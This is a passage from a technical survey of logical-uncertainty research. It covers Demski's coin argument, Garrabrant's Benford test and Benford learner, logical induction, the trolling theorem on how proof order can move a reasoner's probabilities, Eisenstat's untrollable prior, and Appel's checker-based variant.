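Each flip takes 0.881 bits on average, the entropy of the coin. As a group, the few surviving programs predict well, since 30% of them give True for flip 1,001.

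Other programs print nothing about the first 1,000 flips and begin with flip 1,001. No result can contradict them, so they only have to include the number 1,001 in their text. A simple code for it consists of nine zeros followed by its ten binary digits, or 19 bits, so these programs keep a share of about 2⁻¹⁹. The gap widens as the flips accumulate:

| Flips so far | Share left of programs that predict every flip | Share of programs that start with the next flip |
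|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 2⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 2⁻⁸⁸¹ | 2⁻¹⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | about 2^(−881,000) | 2⁻³⁹ |

Both groups also need some fixed program text, which the table leaves out. Even if the silent programs needed 100 more bits of this text, they would dominate after about 130 flips. No result has eliminated any of these programs, so the group's predictions don't reflect the results. If half of them assign True to the next flip, the prior's probability of True stays near 0.5 instead of approaching 0.3.

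Demski then removes the simplifications. Later draws don't help, because they come from the same distribution and only fill in flips that the first program left open. Programs that print other kinds of sentences don't help either, because one can compare theories that imply all the results so far with theories that imply none of them.

Demski called this "only a proof sketch with a hole at the end". The hole is that many programs make claims about some past flips but not all of them, and Demski couldn't rule out that these rescue the prior. A group that predicts every tenth flip keeps a share of 2⁻⁸⁸ after 1,000 flips, which is far too little to matter. A group that predicts only flips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has made ten predictions by then and keeps about 2⁻⁹, which is more than the silent programs have. But it makes no claim about flip 1,001, and ten results are weak evidence about a coin.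 Demski thought a rescue very unlikely, because programs can learn only by making predictions that may eliminate them, and every prediction reduces the group's share.

### Demski's correction

A bigger problem with the argument turned out to be how it handles the results of the coin flips. In *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision*, Demski writes that the argument seems to work if the reasoner adds the flips as axioms, but fails if the reasoner updates on them by Bayes' rule. *The Two-Update Problem* treats this difference as a general feature of such priors. The same difference already appeared in the run of the random-sentence process with two atomic sentences.

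Under Bayes' rule, the process runs without the results, and the reasoner then keeps only the runs whose finished theories agree with all 1,000 flips. A program that starts with flip 1,001 is silent about the earlier flips, so later draws must match them. The probability that they do is typically at most about 2⁻⁸⁸¹. Runs that begin with a silent program therefore have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁹ × 2⁻⁸⁸¹ = 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ and no longer dominate, so Demski concludes that "there's no problem".

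Comparing the random-program prior directly with Solomonoff's prior confirms this and avoids the hole. Some program of ℓ bits simulates Solomonoff's machine and prints each bit of its output as a sentence about S. The random-program prior draws this program first with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the sentences it prints are always consistent with PA, if PA is consistent. The random-program prior therefore gives every sequence of results at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. In the terms of Demski's 2012 paper, it multiplicatively dominates Solomonoff's prior. It needs at most ℓ more bits of evidence than Solomonoff's prior does, so it learns the 30 percent frequency.

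With this correction, the coin argument also gives no support to Hahn's objection to the random-sentence prior. Hahn's own example doesn't depend on the coin argument, because the preference for short sentences can remain under correct conditioning.

Bayes' rule doesn't help in this way when the results follow from the axioms. Suppose S(n) says that the n-th of a series of long computations outputs 1, and that the outputs look like flips of the biased coin. If PA is the base theory, each of these sentences has probability 0 or 1 from the start, so learning the results changes nothing. Only the unfinished estimates can express uncertainty. The approximation discards a program's list once the checker finds a mistake in it, which has much the same effect as adding the results as axioms. Programs whose lists leave out the outputs that the checker can verify may then dominate after all.

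Demski's discussion group had this kind of sequence in mind when it came up with the coin problem. Demski notes that a proper version of the argument would have to deal with the approximations. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* likewise warns that letting programs choose which sentences to print seems to have bad side effects. Uniform coherence does not help here, because it constrains how the estimates for related sentences fit together, and nothing in PA relates one of these outputs to the next. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect a uniformly coherent approximation to converge to 1/10 for computations that output 1 a tenth of the time.

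## The Benford test: good limits can hide bad estimates

Garrabrant had been working on frequencies like these since May 2015, three months before defining uniform coherence. The introduction to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes that the usual approaches to logical uncertainty all keep some form of logical omniscience. Some researchers assign every theorem probability 1 and study only the independent sentences. Others, like Gaifman in 2004, require omniscience only within a finite set of sentences. Garrabrant thinks researchers have a good reason to keep omniscience, because it makes a system predictable enough to prove theorems about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) later reprinted his account.

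But those theorems don't cover decidable sentences (those the axioms prove or refute), which are the ones a reasoner with limited time most needs help with. Any program that searches through all proofs eventually gives each decidable sentence the right value, 1 or 0, so the limit can't separate good reasoners from bad ones. Garrabrant instead tests the program on harder sentences as it gets more time. In a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each stage, convergence is about what happens along each row, while Garrabrant looks at the diagonal, where the program evaluates sentence n at stage n.

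Suppose that 30% of the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are true, with no discernible pattern, and that a program needs 2ⁿ stages to settle φₙ. If it answers 0.99 until it settles a sentence and the correct 0 or 1 afterward, its answers for each sentence converge to the right value. But on the diagonal, where it judges φₙ at stage n, it always answers 0.99, and its average squared error is about 0.69. A constant answer of 0.3 would have an error of 0.21.

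### First digits of enormous numbers

Benford's law states that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for a 1 and 0.046 for a 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law, and 6 of the first 20 start with a 1.

Some powers of 3 are too large for anyone to work out the first digit. Let 3↑¹k be 3ᵏ, and let each further arrow repeat the operation before it:

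3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

In Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑¹3 is 27, 3↑²3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑³3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) argue that the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that such a number starts with a 1 is log₁₀(2), about 0.301.

The formal test uses a numbering of all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let sₙ be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program M receives a number N and has to output a probability M(N) for sentence N within a time limit that depends on N. It passes the Benford test if M(sₙ) converges to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The time limit can be enormous, such as 3↑¹⁰⁰N steps, but its number of arrows is fixed, so 3↑ⁿ3 eventually outgrows it.

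A program that answers 0.301 to every question passes the Benford test, so the test is only interesting for programs that find the frequency themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also define a generalised test, which requires the right frequency for every sequence of this kind.

### Irreducible patterns

The frequency is the right estimate only if no fast program can do better. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* post of 31 May based the test on the Ackermann numbers, A(n) = n↑ⁿn. If n is a power of 10, so is A(n), and its first digit is 1. A good reasoner should be certain of those cases, although they are too rare to affect the frequency. Garrabrant later replaced A(n) with 3↑ⁿ3 to avoid them. The last digit has the same problem for every n. "A(n) is even" is true for half of all n, but a program can tell which half because A(n) is even exactly when n is, so 1/2 would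 be a poor estimate.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law and that no fast program can find a pattern in them. In their view, any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows the law would work as well.

They express the assumption with the concept of an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. All the sentences in it must be decidable, and some program must recognise the members of S within time T(N), where T is the time limit. Now let W be any other program, K(W) bits long, that selects some members of S within the same time limit. Take the first m sentences that W selects, where m is at least 3, and let r be the fraction of them that are provable. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and m,

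|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

No fast selection rule can find a part of the sequence where the frequency stays away from p. With c = 1, the frequency under a 100-bit rule may differ from p by 0.16 after a million sentences, but by less than 0.002 after ten billion. Longer rules are allowed larger deviations because they can have answers built in, for example as a list of sentences that happen to be true.

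*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns* explains that the rest of the formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads strays from its expected value over an endless series of coin flips. A real coin that lands heads with probability p satisfies the condition with probability 1 for some c, but would violate any bound that shrinks faster.

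### Why the earlier priors carry no such guarantee

The Benford sentences are all decidable, so a program can converge to the random-sentence prior and still fail the test. Demski's algorithm might pass, but its way of drawing sentences gives no reason to expect an estimate of 0.301. Suppose the search is far from determining the first digit of 3↑¹⁰3. If the process draws only "the first digit is a 1" and its negation, with equal weights, the estimate is 1/2. If it also draws the matching sentences for the other eight digits, and the search establishes that exactly one of the nine digits is correct, each digit gets 1/9 by symmetry. Theories about many such numbers at once could move the estimate towards 0.301, but the 90 percent example shows how easily the process settles a short sentence before it draws such a theory.

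Uniform coherence doesn't help the random-program prior here, since estimates of 1/9 for each digit would satisfy it too. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues write that "it is not yet clear" how to reconcile their framework with the one that learns frequencies.

### An attempt based on Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior learns frequencies well, so in June 2015 Garrabrant tried to adapt it. The method in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* predicts whether sentence N has a proof below a certain length:

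1. Work out the answers for the first n sentences, where n is much smaller than N.
2. Draw random programs, which may flip coins, until one quickly gets all n answers right. Short programs come up more often.
3. Use that program's answer for sentence N.

Garrabrant had expected this to work because a program that handles the Benford sentences badly competes with modified copies that handle them better. Suppose a program answers them by fair coin flips. A modified copy that answers "true" with probability 0.301 gains about 0.117 bits per sentence on average. If the copy starts with 300 bits less weight than the original, it catches up after about 2,550 Benford sentences.

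A commenter worried that a different bad program might be ahead at every stage, so that the good one never wins. Garrabrant replied that a program that picks one of these rivals at random would then also beat the good program. The method penalises program length more heavily than Solomonoff's prior does to make this argument work.

According to Garrabrant, the method passes a weak form of the test, in which the program knows that only the Benford sentences count, but probably fails the full one. It rewards programs for getting all the answers right together, not for giving each question the right probability. The counterexample uses three sentences:

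- **a:** A(n) starts with a 1.
- **b:** A(A(n)) starts with a 1.
- **t:** a and b are both true or both false.

When a program reaches t, it has no time to work out a or b. Both look like independent coin flips, so t should get 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579. Sentence b comes so much later in the list that the program then has time to work out a and look up its answer to t. If a is true and the program answered "true" to t, it must also answer "true" to b. Otherwise one of the two answers is wrong, and the method will eventually discard the program. The surviving programs therefore give b a probability of 0.579 if a is true and 0.421 if a is false. The right answer is 0.301 in both cases.

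Demski doubted that the example works as stated, but he did not dispute that the method has a problem. A program can store the truth value of a in its own text. This is worth the extra bits because the fact helps with many later questions. The program can then answer t with probability 0.301 if a is true and 0.699 if a is false. Copying that answer later gives b the correct probability of 0.301.

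Garrabrant replied that the error had only moved to the sentences t, which are also indistinguishable from flips of a biased coin but no longer get 0.579. Garrabrant also proposed a simpler version, limited to questions about b and t. Storing a then takes at least one bit and saves only about 0.1 bits on t, so it is no longer worthwhile. Demski answered, ["I agree, this version works"](*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*), but added that it was still not a proof.

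Demski also states in the walk-through that the wrong probabilities for b average out to 0.301. This is impossible because both probabilities, 0.579 and 0.421, are higher than 0.301. Their weighted average is about 0.47.

In July, Garrabrant constructed a program whose outputs the method gets wrong in the same way, with probabilities that switch between 4/9 and 5/9 where 1/3 is correct. Garrabrant also conjectured that the problem affects any method that scores programs by how many answers they get right and samples them by score and simplicity. The approximation to the random-program prior nearly fits this description, because it discards a program's whole list if it contains a single mistake.

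### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm that does pass, which Garrabrant posted as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Benford Learner*, judges each probability by the frequency among similar sentences. It thus takes on the task of direct inference that Hahn had described in 2013, including the choice of a group to compare with. Given sentence N, it proceeds as follows:

1. List the programs of fewer than log N bits that accept the number N within the time limit. Each one defines a group of sentences that includes sentence N.
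2. For each pair of programs X and Y, go through the earlier sentences that both accept, and stop at the first one that a proof search can't settle in time. Let Q be the number of settled sentences and F the fraction of them that are true.
3. For each candidate probability P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, give the pair a penalty equal to the larger of K(X) and |F − P|√Q / (K(Y)√(log log Q)).
4. For each P and each Y, find the X with the lowest penalty. Then output the P for which the worst Y does the least damage.

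X defines a group to compare sentence N with, and Y is used to search for a part of that group with a different frequency. A probability does well if, for every Y, some simple group still supports it.

The proof that this works has two halves. Let Z be the program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p. If X is Z, by definition no Y can find a part of the pattern where the frequency is far from p, so the penalty for p stays below a constant C however large N gets.

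Now let Y be Z, and take a probability P that differs from p. Only finitely many programs X have fewer than C bits, and the rest already have a penalty of at least C. For each short X, the frequency F converges to p while √Q keeps growing, so the penalty for P eventually exceeds C. With a 100-bit Y and an observed frequency of 0.301, the second part of the penalty for P = 0.5 is about 1.2 after a million settled sentences and 112 after ten billion. The output therefore converges to p.

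This guarantee, too, is about a limit, although along the diagonal, and convergence may be very slow. A pattern that takes a 200-bit program to recognise enters the search only when N reaches 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The proof also requires many settled sentences from the pattern itself. For the Benford sentences, we know only the first two cases, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, neither of which starts with a 1. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the third.

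Other methods can learn such frequencies. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* proves a corresponding result for a class of predictors from complexity theory.

### What the algorithm lacks

The algorithm does not ensure that the probabilities of related sentences are consistent. If each digit gives an irreducible pattern, the estimates for the nine possible first digits still add up to 1 in the limit, because the frequencies in Benford's law add up to 1. But if two sequences of sentences are equivalent and neither is an irreducible pattern, their estimates need not agree.

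The algorithm answers each numbered sentence only once, so Garrabrant and colleagues define its limit on a sentence ψ by asking about ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. If ψ is provable or refutable, this sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 or 0 respectively, so the algorithm converges to the right value. If ψ is independent, they don't know whether it converges. In their 2015 paper, they also leave open whether any program can both pass the generalised test and converge to a coherent function.

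*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* explains that one can't simply use the Benford algorithm for decidable sentences and the random-sentence prior for independent ones, because no program can tell which sentences are independent. The two requirements themselves don't conflict, since the generalised test concerns only decidable sentences and the choice of a coherent prior affects only independent ones.

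### The verdict in 2016

The papers of 2016 treat the earlier priors as correct but insufficient. In the work of Demski, Christiano, and Soares and Fallenstein, probabilities converge to a logically omniscient distribution. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, call this convergence "a fairly weak constraint on the behavior of beliefs at finite time". They also admit that their own algorithm lacks the desirable properties of those approaches, and say that combining the two is an important next step.

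*Logical Induction* calls the prior of Hutter and colleagues "quite desirable", but rules it out because no program can approximate it. It acknowledges that Demski's algorithm was already coherent in the limit, but says that getting theorems right eventually is easy and the "real trick is to recognize patterns in a timely manner", before finding proofs. It similarly objects that Christiano's report, by relaxing coherence until the reasoner has proved that one sentence implies another, doesn't determine which probabilities the reasoner should have before then.

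*Logical Induction* combined properties that the earlier priors and the Benford algorithm had offered only separately. Its computable algorithm converges to a coherent and non-dogmatic function. Before reaching the limit, it also learns to respect logical relations between sentences and learns the frequencies of sequences that look random to any reasoner with the same running time. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n. These properties all follow from a single criterion. However, the guarantees are still asymptotic, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes, and the paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

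## How the order of proofs can move the probabilities, and Eisenstat's repair

When a longer search finds a new proof, most of the algorithms described so far recalculate their estimates from scratch. The new estimates may not match those the reasoner would have chosen in advance for the case where that proof was found. Demski wanted to guarantee that they match, and in 2016 was looking for a prior that a program can compute to any desired accuracy and then update only by Bayes' rule as proofs arrive.

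Such a prior can't be coherent with respect to PA, but it can obey a weaker logic that a program can decide. Demski then proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that someone can push the reasoner's beliefs almost anywhere by choosing which theorems it updates on.

### Halving the odds with true theorems

The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. It makes four assumptions:

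- A program can compute P.
- P is coherent with respect to propositional logic, which covers only words such as "and", "not" and "implies" and treats "for all x, φ(x)" as a single unit.
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.
- A reasoner who sees a proof of t conditions on t by Bayes' rule.

Take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem t then has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would be below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which recursive inseparability rules out. (If the program can only approximate P, the bound has to be slightly above 1/2, which changes little.)

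Suppose the reasoner now sees a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because any sentence implies a theorem and t is one. The proof eliminates only the cases where x is true and t is false. These make up at least half the probability of x, so the odds of x fall by at least half. For example, if x and t look like independent fair coin flips, three of the four combinations remain, and x is true in one of them, so its probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

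The new probabilities still meet the assumptions, so there is always another theorem that can be used to lower the probability of x. If each implication halves the odds, the probability of x goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17, and reaches 1/1025 after ten implications. To raise it again, one proves that not-x implies theorems that are improbable given not-x. If each of these implications doubles the odds, twenty of them raise the probability of x from 1/1025 to 1024/1025, and the cycle can then repeat.

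Demski compares this to a mathematician who learns that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The mathematician may then find the axiom less plausible. In Demski's case, however, t is a theorem, so there is no good reason to lose confidence in x. In the coin-flip example, a proof of t would return the probability of x to 1/2, but a troll, Demski's word for someone who chooses proofs to manipulate beliefs, doesn't show that proof.

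Demski's main theorem covers a reasoner who conditions on "t is provable" instead of t. The reasoner's probabilities obey GLS, a decidable logic of provability in which whatever is provable is true. Here the troll lowers the probability of "x is not refutable" by proving "x implies t" for a theorem t that the reasoner thinks is probably refutable. This works because if x is not refutable and "x implies t" is provable, then t is not refutable either. Since x implies "x is not refutable", the probability of x has to fall too.

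The troll can also insert such theorems into any existing sequence of proofs. In round n, it halves the odds of the first n suitable sentences n times, then doubles them n times. The probabilities of some sentences then swing between values ever closer to 0 and 1, so they never converge.

The method also works on provable and refutable sentences until the reasoner sees a proof or a refutation, so in the meantime the reasoner can be almost certain of something false. This is a problem even for someone who doesn't care about sentences that can never be proved or refuted.

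### A troll that just lists the theorems

Demski was more worried about the reasoner's own theorem prover than about malicious strangers. The prover might happen to find proofs in a bad order, even without searching for the most damaging ones. In a May 2016 follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski argues that a single fixed sequence misleads every prior of this kind.

Let t₁, t₂, t₃, … be a list of all the theorems of PA, and show the reasoner "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on. In the simpler version, the first n implications multiply the odds of x by

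P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ given x).

This number can't level off above 0. If it levelled off at 0.2, say, it would at some point be below 0.22. Given x and the theorems up to that point, the probability that all the remaining theorems hold would be at least 0.2/0.22, or about 0.91. Every theorem would then have a probability of at least 0.91 and every refutable sentence at most 0.09, so a program could separate them, which is impossible. The number therefore goes to 0, and so does the probability of x.

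During a discussion at MIRI, someone had suggested that the reasoner should consider where its information comes from, just as the colours of the balls a person picks from a pit to show you may reveal more about the person than about the pit. But predicting the troll doesn't help here, even if the reasoner has far more computing power. The reasoner is safe if it has already proved the theorems itself, but then the order of its own proofs matters. In June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called GLS-coherence "highly questionable" as a model of bounded rationality, partly because of the trolling theorem.

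### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way around the result, and Demski wrote up the method in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The method draws sentences as the random-sentence prior does, but discards one only if it contradicts the list so far by propositional logic alone.

P(φ) is again the probability that φ ever gets onto the list. A program can always make the weaker check with a truth table, though the table doubles in size with each new unit. But with this check, the process may well add "0 = 1", because propositional logic alone can't show that it is false.

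The weaker check also makes P computable. As long as neither φ nor not-φ follows from the list, the process can draw either. If each has a weight of at least 0.001, the probability that 7,000 draws leave φ unsettled is below 0.999⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. A program can therefore calculate in advance how many draws it needs for a given accuracy. The random-sentence prior has a similar bound on the number of draws, but no bound on the time needed to find contradictions.

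Eisenstat's main idea is to interpret the list as the order in which facts are revealed to the reasoner. When the reasoner sees its n-th theorem, φ, it updates by conditioning on "the n-th sentence on the list is φ", not just on φ. The sentences revealed so far affect later draws only by contradicting some of them, so this amounts to running the process with those sentences already on the list.

Before the reasoner learns whether φ is true, the next draw is φ with probability at least μ(φ) and not-φ with probability at least μ(not-φ). Therefore

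μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not-φ),

whatever theorems the reasoner has seen and in whatever order. Of the four assumptions of the 2016 result, Eisenstat drops only the last. The same prior would still be vulnerable if the reasoner conditioned on the theorems themselves.

A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. A troll again announces "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on, and only x, the tᵢ and their negations are left to draw. Each sentence has the same weight as its negation. For x to end up true, the process must draw it before not-x or any not-tᵢ. Once the process has drawn tᵢ, it discards not-tᵢ, so "x implies tᵢ" can no longer rule out x.

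| Implications shown | P(x), conditioning halves the odds | P(x), announcements, weights of the tᵢ keep halving | P(x), announcements, each tᵢ as heavy as x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.363 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.351 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.347 | 0.091 |

In the third column, t₁ has half the weight of x, t₂ a quarter and so on, and P(x) never falls below (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. In the last column, P(x) falls to about 1/(n + 1) after n implications, but the troll eventually runs out of theorems as heavy as x because all the weights add up to 1. If x has weight 0.001, there are at most 499 such theorems, which leaves P(x) at about 0.002.

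### Why the order no longer matters in the end

Eisenstat proved that a sentence's probability converges, which doesn't follow from limits on how far it can move. Suppose φ has weight 0.001 and the reasoner never sees a proof or refutation of it. Some finite set of sentences, including φ and not-φ, leaves out less than 0.00001 of the total weight. Until the process settles φ, its next draw is at least 100 times as likely to be φ as to be from outside the set. So with a probability of about 99%, it settles φ using only sentences from the set.

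In those runs, an announcement can change P(φ) only by ruling out combinations of truth values for the sentences in the set. There are finitely many combinations, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out new ones, and from then on P(φ) moves by at most about 0.01. A larger set makes this margin smaller. Announcing the same sentences in a different order eventually rules out the same combinations, so P(φ) approaches the same limit.

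If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with respect to PA and equals the random-sentence prior with PA's axioms on the list from the start. When a list of sentences contradicts PA, PA proves that they are not all true, and the reasoner can detect the contradiction by propositional logic once it has seen that theorem. Eisenstat's prior therefore reaches Demski's original probabilities by Bayesian updates alone. No program can compute how close it is to them, because no program can determine in general whether the announcements will rule out any more combinations.

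### What the prior doesn't learn

Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version that Demski published in March 2018, questioned how much the bounds achieve. Only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level, and for all the others, the bounds allow a troll to move the probability across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For a 20-bit sentence with weight 2⁻²⁰, the bounds only prevent the probability from falling below about one in a million. The reply was that the probabilities still converge, but that doesn't make them any more reliable before they converge.

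A more basic problem is that the reasoner never revises its view of how announcements are chosen. One comment gives the example of seeing one blue block after another. The prior "just sticks with its prior on red and blue blocks", so the run of blue blocks doesn't raise the probability that the next one is blue.

The same happens with laws and frequencies. Suppose the reasoner hears that raven 1 is black, then raven 2, and so on up to a million. Under ordinary conditioning, "all ravens are black" would gain probability because it predicted these observations. Here the announcements are only added to the list, and the process then draws the law or its negation with the same relative weights as before. The announcement that raven 7 is black can restore the probability the law lost when the reasoner heard that the law implies it, but it does little more.

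A new flip of a coin that lands True 30% of the time likewise gets a probability near 1/2, however many results the reasoner has seen. Bayes' rule overcame Demski's coin argument against the random-program prior, but it doesn't help here because conditioning on an announcement has the same effect as adding an axiom.

Announcements also make Hahn's 90 percent example harder to dismiss. A commenter had objected that Hahn imposed the 90 percent statement from the start instead of conditioning on it, but with announcements, imposing it from the start is the correct update. So once the reasoner has seen the theorems that connect the statement to its instances, short instances such as φ(7) should get about 0.5, at least if rules that cover many instances at once have little weight. The illustrated post still calls logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

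### Appel's version with programs

Appel looked for the matching version of the random-program prior in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, posted nine days after Demski's write-up. The obvious approach, drawing programs that print sentences, makes P impossible to compute. A program that has run for a trillion steps may still print φ later, so no fixed number of steps is enough to estimate P(φ).

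Appel therefore draws programs that check lists. Each one reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the length of the list. Propositional consistency is one such constraint. Another rejects any list that contains both "program Q prints φ" and not-φ, which expresses trust in Q without requiring the reasoner to know what Q will print. Each round goes as follows:

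1. Draw a checker at random. Add it to the pool if it accepts every stage of the list so far within the time limit.
2. Draw a sentence φ and run each checker in the pool on the list extended by φ, and on the list extended by not-φ. Permanently remove checkers that run out of time or reject both.
3. Compare the total weight of the checkers that accept only φ with that of the checkers that accept only not-φ. Add φ with a probability equal to the first group's share, and otherwise add not-φ. Permanently remove the group that loses.

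When the reasoner updates on true theorems, a checker for a true constraint is never eliminated, but a rival that disagrees with it about one of those theorems is. Each rival can be eliminated only once and their total weight is finite, so the weight of the rivals that have yet to be eliminated in this way shrinks towards 0. Appel expects the prior to learn every true constraint that a program can check in the allowed time, but gives only an informal argument for this.

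Appel also hoped to replace full propositional consistency with a quicker check. Full consistency allows no doubt about a long combination of "and", "or" and "not" that would take a very long time to evaluate, although people do have such doubts. A weaker constraint could forbid only lists that contain some sentences together with an explicit statement that they can't all be true.

An update to the post describes a flaw in this idea. The list can reach a point where adding either φ or not-φ breaks the weaker constraint. Step 2 then removes the checker, so the prior would become nearly certain that a constraint which has always held will eventually fail. Appel suggested stopping the process at such a point and rescaling the probabilities of φ and not-φ to add to 1. A program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with "really loose" bounds.

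Appel saw no good way to combine the method with predicting sequences. Suppose a checker accepts a list only if its n-th sentence is the n-th theorem that some program Q prints. That condition is quick to check and might describe the announcements perfectly. But step 2 draws φ at random, and usually neither φ nor not-φ is the theorem that Q prints next, so the checker rejects both and drops out.

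### A limit on learning from announcements

A better method can't fully solve this problem. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), which continues the work on trolling, argues that even plausible assumptions about how a reasoner treats a speaker are incompatible with computability.

Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker will eventually announce all the theorems of PA and nothing else. Suppose the reasoner considers the speaker honest, so it gives each sentence at least the probability that the speaker will ever announce it. If H reaches a probability of 0.6, every theorem has a probability of at least 0.6, including those the speaker hasn't announced yet. Every refutable sentence has a probability of at most 0.4, because its negation is a theorem. A program that computed these probabilities could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences,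 which no program can do.

Demski later thought this would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior richer ways to learn. A computable prior can still learn many things about the speaker, but if it trusts what the speaker says, it can't become confident of a rule that generates all the theorems.

The question came up again in 2026, when Mercier and colleagues asked for a computable function that "learns *logically*". They cite none of this work, but Eisenstat's prior already meets the weaker condition they proposed, that A and "A implies B" together make B certain, because every propositionally coherent prior does. Garrabrant's argument therefore applies to one natural way of carrying out their suggestion. If the function is computable and propositionally coherent and gives no theorem probability 0, and a reasoner simply conditions on each new theorem, then the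 order in which the proofs arrive can change the reasoner's probabilities.
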